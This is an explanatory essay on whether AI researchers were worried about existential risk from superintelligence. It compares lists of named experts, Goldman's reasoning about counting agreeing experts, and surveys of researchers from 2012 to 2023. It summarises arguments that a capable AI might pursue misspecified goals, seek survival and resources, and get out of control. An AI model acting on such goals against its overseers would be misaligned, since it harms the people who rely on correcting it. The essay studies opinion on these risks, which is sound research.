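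These questions distinguish levels of concern much better than a loose quotation can. A researcher who answered "50% by 2040" to the first and "close to zero" to the last would clearly be unworried, but the first answer alone might have been enough to put them on Alexander's list. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* includes Littman, whom Naam quoted, and Legg and Schmidhuber, whom Alexander quoted. Kruel obtained Legg's ranking of AI as the century's greatest risk. But he was writing informally for a community blog whose readers had helped to word the questions, and he could publish answers only from people who replied.

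Later in 2015, MIRI published a larger compilation, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. Edge.org had asked nearly 200 public intellectuals for essays on the question "What do you think about machines that think?", with a prompt that mentioned Bostrom, existential risk and Hawking's warning. MIRI excerpted the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Although MIRI had a strong opinion of its own, it selected essays by the writers' occupations rather than their opinions, which makes this collection fairer than Naam's or Alexander's. Edge.org's choice of contributors was still far from random, and MIRI cautioned that the excerpts did not summarise whole essays.

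In about six of the 32 excerpts, the writer warns that advanced AI itself could be seriously dangerous, and in about eight, the writer plays down that fear. The other 18 are mixed or about something else, such as privacy, the law or salt marshes. Some excerpts could be classified differently, so they do not show whether calm or alarm was more common.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was the most emphatic of the eight. He wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", and compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives would soon follow. He explained that a program could label a photograph of a baby with a toy without having the general competence of a person who could do the same. Norvig doubted that intelligence was as powerful as Good had supposed. He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and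 was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either. Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig, was among the six who warned.

Four of the six warnings came from Russell, Omohundro, Tallinn and Yudkowsky. MIRI disclosed that Russell, Omohundro and Tallinn were its advisers and that Yudkowsky was its researcher. The other two warnings came from Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Josh Bongard, a roboticist. Bongard thought that machines told to survive, reproduce and improve would probably leave humans "a very short window of time" to study them.

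Dietterich divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover new ways to simplify hard problems, design new computing methods, and give those methods the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He considered only the last step dangerous, and he could not rule out an explosion if that step happened often enough. But he thought it was easy in practice to limit the resources a new system could use, because engineers did so every day when they tested things. Because he accepted that the danger was possible but believed ordinary engineering could deal with it, his position would have fitted badly on either Naam's list or Alexander's.

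Legg also appears in the digest, as co-author of an essay with Hassabis and Suleyman. They noted that "doomsday images" of AI were appearing in the media and replied that "the reality is not so extreme". Most of the excerpt is about how AI could help with the world's urgent problems, and Naam could have quoted it unchanged.

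## What a list of names can and cannot prove

Russell alone was enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher was worried. The other names on Alexander's list made it harder to dismiss Russell as an eccentric, but they could not show how common the worry was. A list of *k* worried people in a field of *N* shows only that at least *k*/*N* of the field is worried. Any number of the people left off the list, from none to all, could be worried too.

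### How low the floor is

Calculating the floor requires an estimate of the field's size. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences to take a survey. If those authors stand in for the field, Alexander's ten living researchers would be 0.6% of it, and the three who clearly described a catastrophic risk in their own words would be 0.2%. The whole profession was much larger, so the true floor was lower.

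A floor this low is compatible with almost any mix of opinion among researchers. The last column of the table shows how many randomly chosen researchers a compiler would have to look up, on average, to find ten who are worried.

| Share of the field that is worried | Worried researchers | Names to look up |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | About 480 |
| 10% | 163 | About 100 |
| 50% | 817 | About 20 |

Alexander could have filled a list of ten whether 33 researchers were worried or 817. Only the length of the search would differ, and he didn't report how many people he had considered. MIRI and FLI also helped him and knew where to look, so he could have finished quickly in any of the three cases.

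The names of people presented as unworried are no more informative. Sofge, Sherman and Naam together cited nine people from AI, also about 0.6% of 1,634. Even if everyone cited on both sides held the view attributed to them, the worried share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.4%.

In a 2017 post on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner wrote that journalists could put together a long list of very smart people who were not worried about AI and another of very smart people who were. This reminded him of economists arguing about the minimum wage, and he concluded that the experts did not know enough to say who was right. Perhaps they didn't, but two long lists don't show this, because a field in which 98% of people agree can also supply them.

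Grace (2017) published some of the survey's results in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, where she wrote that a good collection of quotations could show that worry about AI was no longer a fringe view. But she had found it hard to get a clear picture of opinion without knowing how many names there were in total, how eminent they were and which opinions were more likely to be published.

### A smaller and more eminent field

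Alexander wanted to list the most prestigious researchers, so he could reply that he was not trying to represent 1,634 conference authors, many of them students. If 100 people had met his standard, his ten would be 10% of them, and if only 50 had, they would be 20%. Either figure would be a much higher minimum for the share of researchers who were concerned, but he did not say who else met the standard, so nobody can tell which is closer.

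Some eminent groups do have a definite membership, so a list of names can show the minimum share of members who were concerned. Alexander identified two of his ten, McAllester and Sutton, as Fellows of AAAI. If AAAI had 200 Fellows, those two would show that at least 1% of Fellows were concerned. The minimum can be much higher for a small group. Only two people wrote the standard AI textbook, so Russell's concern meant that at least half of them were worried.

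The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* identified signers of the 2023 statement by the textbooks they had written. By then, the signers included both people who wrote the standard AI textbook, at least two of the three who wrote the standard textbook on deep learning, and at least one of the two who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

These figures are correct, and it matters that such people signed. But anyone who has already seen the names can usually find a small group in which most members are on the list. In 2015, a sceptic could have pointed out that LeCun and Ng, who led AI research at Facebook and Baidu, were both unworried, so that group would also give a figure of 100%. Someone compiling a list can avoid this problem by choosing the group before finding out what its members think.

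### Are ten experts ten pieces of evidence?

A list of names gives a minimum number of worried researchers, regardless of how they reached their views. Ten who all studied under the same professor still count as ten. But how they reached their views matters a great deal when judging whether they are right.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. Counting how many experts hold each view can be badly misleading. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from the followers' agreement, even if the guru is usually right.

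Goldman showed this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the hypothesis that superintelligence is dangerous, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The likelihood ratio for their two opinions together is

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

A blind follower agrees with X every time, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right. Goldman called this kind of person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's opinion counts as extra evidence for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right.

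Suppose, for illustration, that an expert is twice as likely to believe in the danger if it is real as if it is not. Ten experts' beliefs would have a combined likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if each expert had reached that belief independently, but only 2 if nine of them had adopted it from the tenth.

Alexander's ten fall somewhere in between. Legg took his doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Switzerland, where Hutter supervised him and Schmidhuber was a director. Shanahan and Davison were both professors at Imperial College London. Counting each institution as one opinion would leave seven opinions and cut the ratio from 1,024 to 128. Ideas also spread between institutions. Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining the danger, Omohundro took up Yudkowsky's call for "friendly AI", and Schmidhuber endorsed Russell. Goldman warned that even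 experts who have never directly influenced each other often owe their views to the same third person.

But seven is probably too harsh. Goldman accepted that people can learn an argument from a colleague, look hard for flaws in it and end up agreeing, and that their agreement is then some evidence. The three from the Swiss institute also did not agree completely. Schmidhuber expected an intelligence explosion within a few decades, Hutter thought that faster machines would not necessarily become more intelligent, and Legg was much more worried about disaster than either of them sounded.

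The philosopher Zach Barnett argued that the strength of expert agreement as evidence depends on whether an observer should have expected the experts to agree. If two people were certain to reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one person's. A student writing a thesis called *Machine Superintelligence* and his supervisor were always likely to both take the subject seriously. It was harder to predict that the student would rank AI as the greatest risk of the century, so an outsider learns more from that opinion.

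David Coady argued in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion can have some value, because a researcher who could have followed any of several colleagues and chose Russell may have chosen well. If researchers tend to follow people who are right, the second bracket in the formula is greater than 1.

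The unworried researchers were not fully independent either. Two of the four people in Sofge's article about Gates, George and Phoenix, ran the same company. The other two, LeCun and Bengio, were partly repeating each other, since LeCun cited Bengio to support his view that there was "quite a bit of time."

### Insiders, outsiders and bias

Harald K, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, raised a different objection to Alexander's list. He thought that an unreasonable number of astrophysicists believed in past or present microbial life on Mars, probably because people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to go into the field. He was therefore not surprised that some AI researchers believed in superintelligence. He added that AI had a long history of exaggerated promises.

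Alexander answered that anybody who distrusted AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant had ruled out trusting anyone. Another commenter, Steve Johnson, replied that each group could be untrustworthy for its own reason. He doubted that anyone could be an expert on superintelligence when nobody had properly defined intelligence. He still trusted people who had built working AI far more than he trusted MIRI.

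Johnson was right that distrusting both groups is consistent, but a biased opinion can still be evidence. If bias cut the likelihood ratio for each expert from 2 to 1.2, ten independent experts would still have a combined ratio of about 6. A third commenter pointed out that giving everyone else's opinion no weight amounts to trusting oneself completely.

Harald K's objection is also much stronger against some of the five levels of concern than others. People who think human-level AI is achievable are more likely to spend their careers on it, so a poll of the field would probably exaggerate the case for level 1 (superintelligence is possible). The forecasts by Moravec and Davison should count for less for this reason. It is less clear why this self-selection would favor people who expect a catastrophe. Some may have entered AI because they feared it, but optimism about a technology is more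 likely to make its developers underrate the danger.

Sumner made a similar point about researchers who weren't worried. He was "not at all reassured" by their calm because he would expect it even if there were hidden dangers, so he saw it as little evidence of safety. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy went further and called most AI researchers the "wrong experts". He wrote that somebody who knows everything about cement does not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. He also compared AI researchers' conflict of interest with that of the tobacco companies, which had assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

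Conflicts of interest can have large effects. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI researchers also had interests at stake in 2015, and Bengio was open about them. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, he said that people in his field were really worried about "fear-mongering", which might drive away students and investors and might lead "crazy people" who believed the claims to attack researchers. These are understandable reasons to want calmer headlines, and researchers would have them whether or not superintelligence was dangerous.

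Yampolskiy's argument about cement, however, disqualifies Sutton and Davison as well as LeCun, since none of the three specialised in safety. If only safety researchers count as experts, nearly all the experts will be people who chose the subject because they already thought it important, and Harald K's objection applies much more strongly to them.

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a layperson's best guide. Anyone in Santa Fe on the right day can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse there, but nobody in 2015 had a comparable record on superintelligence. Goldman also suggested watching which side answers the other's objections, and neither side did this especially well. Ng and others dismissed the idea of conscious machines, but Bostrom's argument does not require machines to be conscious. Alexander's post does not answer Littman's serious objection from the theory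 of computation.

### Did sceptics and believers agree?

Alexander worried that his list would make the field look divided into two hostile camps, which he thought it was not. As he saw it, the sceptics kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level and that it would be idiotic to ban research. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the "AI risk movement" did too. He wrote that both sides wanted to get "a couple of bright people" working on the early stages of the problem without panicking. He also did not think that forecasts divided them. The latest date in Stuart Armstrong's table of AI predictions was Armstrong's own, and Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute.

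Alexander's main evidence was that LeCun and Horvitz, two of the best-known sceptics, had both supported early precautions.

LeCun had told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". A year later, Popular Science reported that he stressed that human-level AI was a difficult, "if not hopeless", goal, though the quoted phrase may be the magazine's. In the statement that Alexander quoted, LeCun proposed guidelines and ethics panels as precautions, like those that biologists set up before genetic engineering became common.

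Horvitz's case is clearer. After his well-known remark that he did not expect a loss of control, he went on to say in the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use. He was optimistic at least partly because he expected people to take precautions, so it would be a mistake to cite him as evidence that precautions were unnecessary.

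Dietterich and Horvitz set out this position more fully in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (October 2015). They wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating a possible loss of control, even if they consider the danger slight and distant. But they thought it was more important for the field to concentrate on nearer problems, including software bugs, cyberattacks, the effects of automation on wages, and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine follows a badly worded instruction too literally. They noted that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this last problem.

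The table compares the two sceptics with Russell, based on what each had said by the end of 2015.

| Level of concern | LeCun | Horvitz | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is possible | Probably, but far off | Unsure | Yes |
| 2. It could be catastrophic | Allowed for it | Yes, the stakes were high | Yes |
| 3. The chance is not negligible | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| 4. Research should start now | Yes, but without hurry | Yes | Yes |
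| 5. It should be a top priority | No | No, nearer risks came first | Not yet, but it would become central |

All three accepted level 4, so Alexander was right about the people he chose. But his claim was about how common this view was among sceptics, and he supported it with only two names. Critics could accuse Naam of the same mistake about AI researchers. Other sceptics fit Alexander's claim less well. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that Littman welcomed open discussion, but mainly as a way to counter opposition to AI. Brooks thought the fears had no serious basis.

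Level 4 can also cover very different plans, such as LeCun's ethics panels and Russell's technical work on how machines could learn human values. The phrase "a couple of bright people" also understated what the worried side wanted, given that Musk had just put up $10 million. One of Alexander's readers said he would like more than a few people to work on the problem, and jokingly called himself a fanatic.

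Alexander acknowledged "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". He traced them mostly to the possibility of a hard takeoff, in which AI improves so suddenly that events get out of control before anyone can respond. If this is likely, researchers have to solve the safety problem beforehand, but if progress is gradual, they can deal with much of it as it arises.

Suppose that human-level AI is *T* years away, that there will then be *W* years of warning before AI becomes dangerous, and that the safety research will take *S* years. The research has to start within *T* + *W* − *S* years. If *T* and *S* are both 30, it has to start today if a sudden takeoff leaves no warning, but it could wait 20 years if there will be 20 years of warning. Two researchers could therefore agree about when human-level AI will arrive and how long the safety research will take, but disagree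 about whether the work is urgent because they expect different amounts of warning.

Alexander suspected that most AI researchers with opinions did not understand the possibility of a hard takeoff, but some understood it and thought it unlikely. Littman had argued against an intelligence explosion four months earlier, in the part of his essay that Naam left out. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that an explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They conceded that nobody had studied the question deeply and that machines redesigning themselves might still make significant jumps.

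This disagreement does not divide people the way the two lists do. McAllester, one of the three people on Alexander's list who most clearly warned of catastrophe, expected the early stages of advanced AI to be safe. That would give researchers a period of warning, which a hard takeoff would not.

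## How the lists compare with surveys of researchers

Three surveys of AI researchers between 2012 and 2016 included questions about superintelligence or human-level machines. Unlike the lists, they can show how common a view was, but they covered very different groups, and only two included a question about danger.

The surveys' organisers had their own opinions about AI risk. Bostrom helped run the first survey, Etzioni ran the second to check Bostrom's results, and FLI helped pay for the third.

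In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial". Vincent Müller and Bostrom described this result alongside their own in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

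### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents were told to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

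The average depends heavily on who answered:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the replies and gave the highest average. They belonged to a small part of the field that wanted to build machines with general abilities, while most AI researchers worked on specialised tasks. The Greek association and the most cited authors together averaged about 7%, compared with about 22% for the other two groups.

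Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed FLI's 2015 letter, criticised the sample in Müller and Bostrom's survey because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). He thought people who worked on general AI were likely to expect it early, and they had also been the keenest to reply. In Walsh's own survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's. Readers of a news website, whom Walsh also surveyed, gave 2039. Walsh asked only about jobs and dates, so his survey doesn't show whether his respondents were less worried about catastrophe.

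Müller and Bostrom's invitation may also have attracted people who already took the subject seriously. It said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Many people in the first two groups also knew who was asking, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences they attended. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered. Those three did not expect human-level AI especially late, but they are far too few to show whether people who took the subject seriously were more likely to reply.

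Some participants disliked having to assume that the machine would exist. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* includes a complaint from Tom Ziemke that this forced "non-believers" to answer a question that made little sense to them. Because of this assumption, the answers also overstate the total risk. Someone who saw a 50% chance that people would ever build such a machine, and an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did, would put the total risk at 4%.

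The 29 highly cited authors are the most relevant comparison with the lists, because Alexander and Naam also wanted to know what eminent researchers thought. On average, the 29 put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 8%, so the average for the whole hundred would have been above 2% even if the 71 who did not reply had all put it at zero. But an average can hide a lot of disagreement. The 29 would also have averaged about 8% if two of them had been certain of catastrophe and the other 27 had given it a chance of about 1%.

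### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In March 2016, AAAI sent 193 of its Fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages for the 80 Fellows who replied, from which the numbers of people follow:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
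| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni chose a good group to survey. AAAI had already chosen its Fellows, so nobody could accuse him of picking people for their views on superintelligence. Hinton, Brooks and Norvig were among those who replied. But the conclusion Etzioni drew from the Fellows' answers was flawed.

In September he published the results in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows and wrote that, for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also acknowledged that surveys are very sensitive to wording and choice of respondents.

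Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had asked researchers about dates, not about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had written in his book that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had presented that answer as evidence that experts saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell compared this reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

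They were right that the answer "more than 25 years" is weak evidence of whether a researcher was worried, since worried and unworried researchers were probably about equally likely to choose it. The answer covered everything from 26 years to many centuries, so it could not distinguish Russell from Etzioni, who had signed the same open letter but thought the danger was hundreds of years away.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys were consistent on timing. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had given dates over 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Superintelligence could not come before human-level AI, so Dafoe and Russell were not surprised that most Fellows thought it was at least that far off. Walsh, however, thought it was hard to draw many conclusions from Etzioni's survey, because the question did not specify how probable superintelligence had to be by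 the chosen date and the answer categories were broad.

Müller and Bostrom's survey gave Dafoe and Russell better evidence about danger. They reported that more than half of the highly cited respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher. A few extreme answers are therefore unlikely to explain all the concern in that group. But the figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are only "on balance bad", and a respondent who expected AI to cause lasting unemployment could have chosen the milder category.

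They suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. "Inevitable" overstates the replies, since respondents had only said when they thought it would happen. Still, three-quarters of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence eventually, which is good evidence that the idea was respectable among senior researchers (level 1 of the five levels of concern). The poll provides almost no evidence about the other four levels.

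Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that scientists should use data to judge claims about the risk of AI and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He did not answer the objection that his question was about something else.

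Etzioni was less dismissive in an interview that year than in his headline. He considered malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over a period of 50 or 100 years or more (Carmichael 2016, *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*). Researchers could therefore share his view of the timing without agreeing that the subject was a waste of time.

### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

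In May and June 2016, a third group, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, ran a larger survey that asked both when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it might be (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 machine learning conferences NIPS and ICML, and 352 (21%) responded.

The invitation avoided the main weakness of Müller and Bostrom's email. Grace recalled that it mentioned only "progress in the field" and a payment for taking part, so a researcher who thought the fear of superintelligence was ridiculous would have had no special reason to delete it. The survey was confidential and took about 12 minutes. Etzioni might reasonably have distrusted the organisers' motives, since Dafoe was one of them, but the invitation made it hard for their views to affect who replied.

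The survey defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again assumed that it would exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes. The typical respondent was optimistic overall but did not rule out disaster. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

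The table matches five of the survey's questions to the five levels of concern. The match is approximate because the survey was not designed with these levels in mind.

| Level of concern | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is possible | How likely are machines vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence? | Median 50% |
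| 2. It could be catastrophic | Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | 70% said at least moderately important |
| 3. The chance is not negligible | How likely is an "extremely bad" outcome? | Median 5% |
| 4. Research should start now | Should society give AI safety research more priority? | 47% said more or much more |
| 5. It should be a top priority | How valuable is work on Russell's problem today, compared with other AI problems? | 8% said more or much more valuable |

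AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reprints the version of Russell's argument that respondents saw. Russell first says that consciousness is not the concern. He then makes the same two claims as Bostrom, that people may give a machine the wrong goals and that a capable machine will seek survival and resources.

He illustrated the first claim mathematically. Suppose that a system's behaviour affects *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. Nothing in the objective keeps the remaining *n* − *k* variables at sensible values, and the system will often push them to extremes if this improves the objective even slightly. For example, a self-driving car whose only objective is to minimise travel time will accelerate and brake as hard as it can, regardless of its passengers' comfort.

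The passage did not mention human extinction, so a researcher could accept its argument with only problems like the car's in mind. Russell's name may also have made some people take the argument more seriously. The finding that 70% called the problem at least moderately important is therefore good evidence that researchers accepted the reasoning behind the concern, but weaker evidence that they feared a catastrophe. Only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field.

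Most respondents also did not think the problem was urgent. About 36% considered work on it at least as valuable as work on other AI problems, while 63% considered it less valuable. Some of the 63% may have thought the problem was real but that it was too early to make progress on it. Others may have thought they had better uses for their time.

Only 11% of respondents wanted less safety research, but the question defined it broadly, much as FLI's open letter did. It covered any research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI. The four examples were formal verification, making algorithms easier for people to interpret, policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits, and work on long-term existential risk. Someone could therefore ask for more safety research, or sign the letter, without worrying about superintelligence.

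### A loud minority or the tip of an iceberg

Grace (2017) wrote in *Some survey results!* that it was hard to tell from public statements whether one was hearing "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

Suppose that a field has *N* researchers, that a share *w* of them are worried, and that a share *s* of the worried ones say so in public. The number of public warnings will then be

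*N* × *w* × *s*

With *N* at 1,634, about 49 people will speak out if 3% are worried and all of them say so, or if 60% are worried and only one in 20 of them says so. The lists contained no information about *s*, the share of worried researchers who speak out, so readers could not work out *w*, the share who are worried. A confidential survey can measure *w* directly, at least among the people who answer.

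Grace thought the survey had confirmed that concern was common, which is true of the milder views. Nearly half of the respondents wanted more safety research, and most thought Russell had identified a real problem. The lists named only a few of the many researchers who held views like these. But only a small minority thought the problem deserved priority over other work in AI, so both of Grace's descriptions fit, depending on the level of concern.

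The survey partly supports both sides of the 2015 dispute. Sofge had reported that researchers saw superintelligence as a "low-priority research topic", and most respondents did rate work on Russell's problem below other work in AI. Alexander had argued that many researchers would support some early research without panicking, which also fits the results. But the results contradict any argument from Naam's four quotations that researchers saw nothing to worry about.

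The survey also helps explain why researchers who accepted Russell's argument could still sound dismissive in public. One question was how far people's concerns about the future risks of AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In a post about the 118 answers, Grace (2017) reported that most respondents thought they largely were. Of the 74 who described the misunderstandings, 13 said people underestimated how far away general AI was, seven blamed fiction and six mentioned the belief that AI would be human-like or sentient.

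Grace noted that the question covered both Russell's argument and reporters' fears of "killer sex robots". A researcher might take the first seriously but laugh at the second and tell a journalist that the public was badly misinformed. Littman's remark about computers "suddenly waking up" could have come from such a researcher, although he also disagreed with Bostrom on technical grounds.

Alexander discussed the survey on Slate Star Codex, where he disclosed that its lead author, Grace, was his girlfriend. He concluded that anyone who said real AI researchers did not believe in safety research was "now just empirically wrong", but he accepted that only a very small minority considered the problem an emergency. This summarized the field more fairly than his list could have.

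Alexander also made a less reliable estimate, that about 14% of researchers believed that AI might come soon, might rapidly become superintelligent and might be hostile. He multiplied the shares who seemed to hold each belief (50%, 40% and 70%). He warned that he did not have the individual answers, and without them the share holding all three beliefs could be anything from 0% to 40%.

Alexander also used too high a figure, 50%, for the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of machines surpassing humans within ten years. According to AI Impacts, the median survey respondent gave a 1% chance for that period. Among other respondents, who were asked how long it would take to reach a 10% chance, the median answer was 15 years.

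Those two answers concerned the same event, so they also show how much the wording mattered. The wording had an even larger effect in questions about occupations. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into a forecast that gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people within 45 years. Machines should be able to do every occupation no later than that, but when the researchers were asked about occupations, the figure was 122 years. Many researchers evidently had no settled forecast, and a third said they had thought only a little or very little about when such machines would arrive.

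The 5% estimate for an extremely bad outcome may be similarly unsettled. Grace thought it was worth noticing when scientists gave their own project such a high chance of disaster, but she admitted that it could "easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". People who consider an outcome very unlikely may write 5% or 1% without a reason to prefer either. The difference matters because a 5% risk of extinction is five times a 1% risk, but it matters less for the dispute about the lists, since either answer is compatible with wanting some research.

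### The people who did not answer

For every researcher who answered the 2016 survey, nearly four did not, and their views are unknown. By Grace's count, 355 people answered the question about outcomes, slightly more than the paper's total of 352. The median answer gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, so at least 178 of the 355 gave it a chance of 5% or more.

That is about 11% of the 1,634 researchers contacted, even if every nonrespondent would have given less than 5%. The share would be about 34% if 30% of nonrespondents would have given at least 5%, and about 90% if all of them would have. The range of possible shares is therefore wide unless we assume that nonrespondents resembled respondents. Still, a minimum of 11% is much more informative than the minimum of 0.6% that Alexander's ten names could establish.

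The true share was probably closer to the middle than to either end. The invitation did not reveal the topic, so views about danger should have had little effect on who started the survey, but they could have affected who finished it. About a quarter of those who agreed to take part stopped before reaching the question about outcomes, after seeing questions about machines replacing human workers. Some may have stopped because they found the subject silly or ran out of time.

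Grace and colleagues compared public information about respondents and a random sample of 399 people who had not responded. The nonrespondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Both differences were statistically significant, though Grace and colleagues described them as small.

The lists were about eminent researchers, so comparing them with surveys requires knowing whether eminent researchers' views differed from those of others. Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level machines, but they did not report a similar test for views about danger. Senior researchers might have been less worried because they had seen earlier promises about AI fail, or more worried because some had had more time to think about where their field was going. The best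 survey evidence about eminent researchers' views on catastrophe is still the 29 replies that Müller and Bostrom received from the most cited authors.

A panel could not fill this gap because its members were not a random sample of the profession. This was true of the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and of the study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the long-running Stanford project that Horvitz had outlined. The study panel, which published a report in 2016, included Brooks and Etzioni, who had both publicly dismissed fears of superintelligence, and Brynjolfsson, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Its report shows only what the members were willing to publish together.

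### Later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, keeping almost all of the questions the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 survey was much larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

The typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe had barely changed. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four slightly different ways. The median answer was 10% for one wording and 5% for the others. But a median can hide strong concern among a minority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI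 came to outperform humans at every task.

On one of the four wordings, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates can produce a gap like this. Because medians and averages can differ this much, Alexander's comparison of the 2016 survey with the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey needs care. He thought the results looked much the same, but the 5% in the first was a median and the 8% in the second was an average.

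An audience can answer the same question very differently from a profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that used a slightly altered version at a Harvard event on existential risk. Before the event started, the median audience member chose the 40–60% range. The wording and the date may explain some of the difference, but people who attend such an event are also unusually likely to be worried about the risk. A poll of the Puerto Rico participants would have had a similar problem.

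In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for researchers' views when comparing them with the answers of 241 AI models. That month, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

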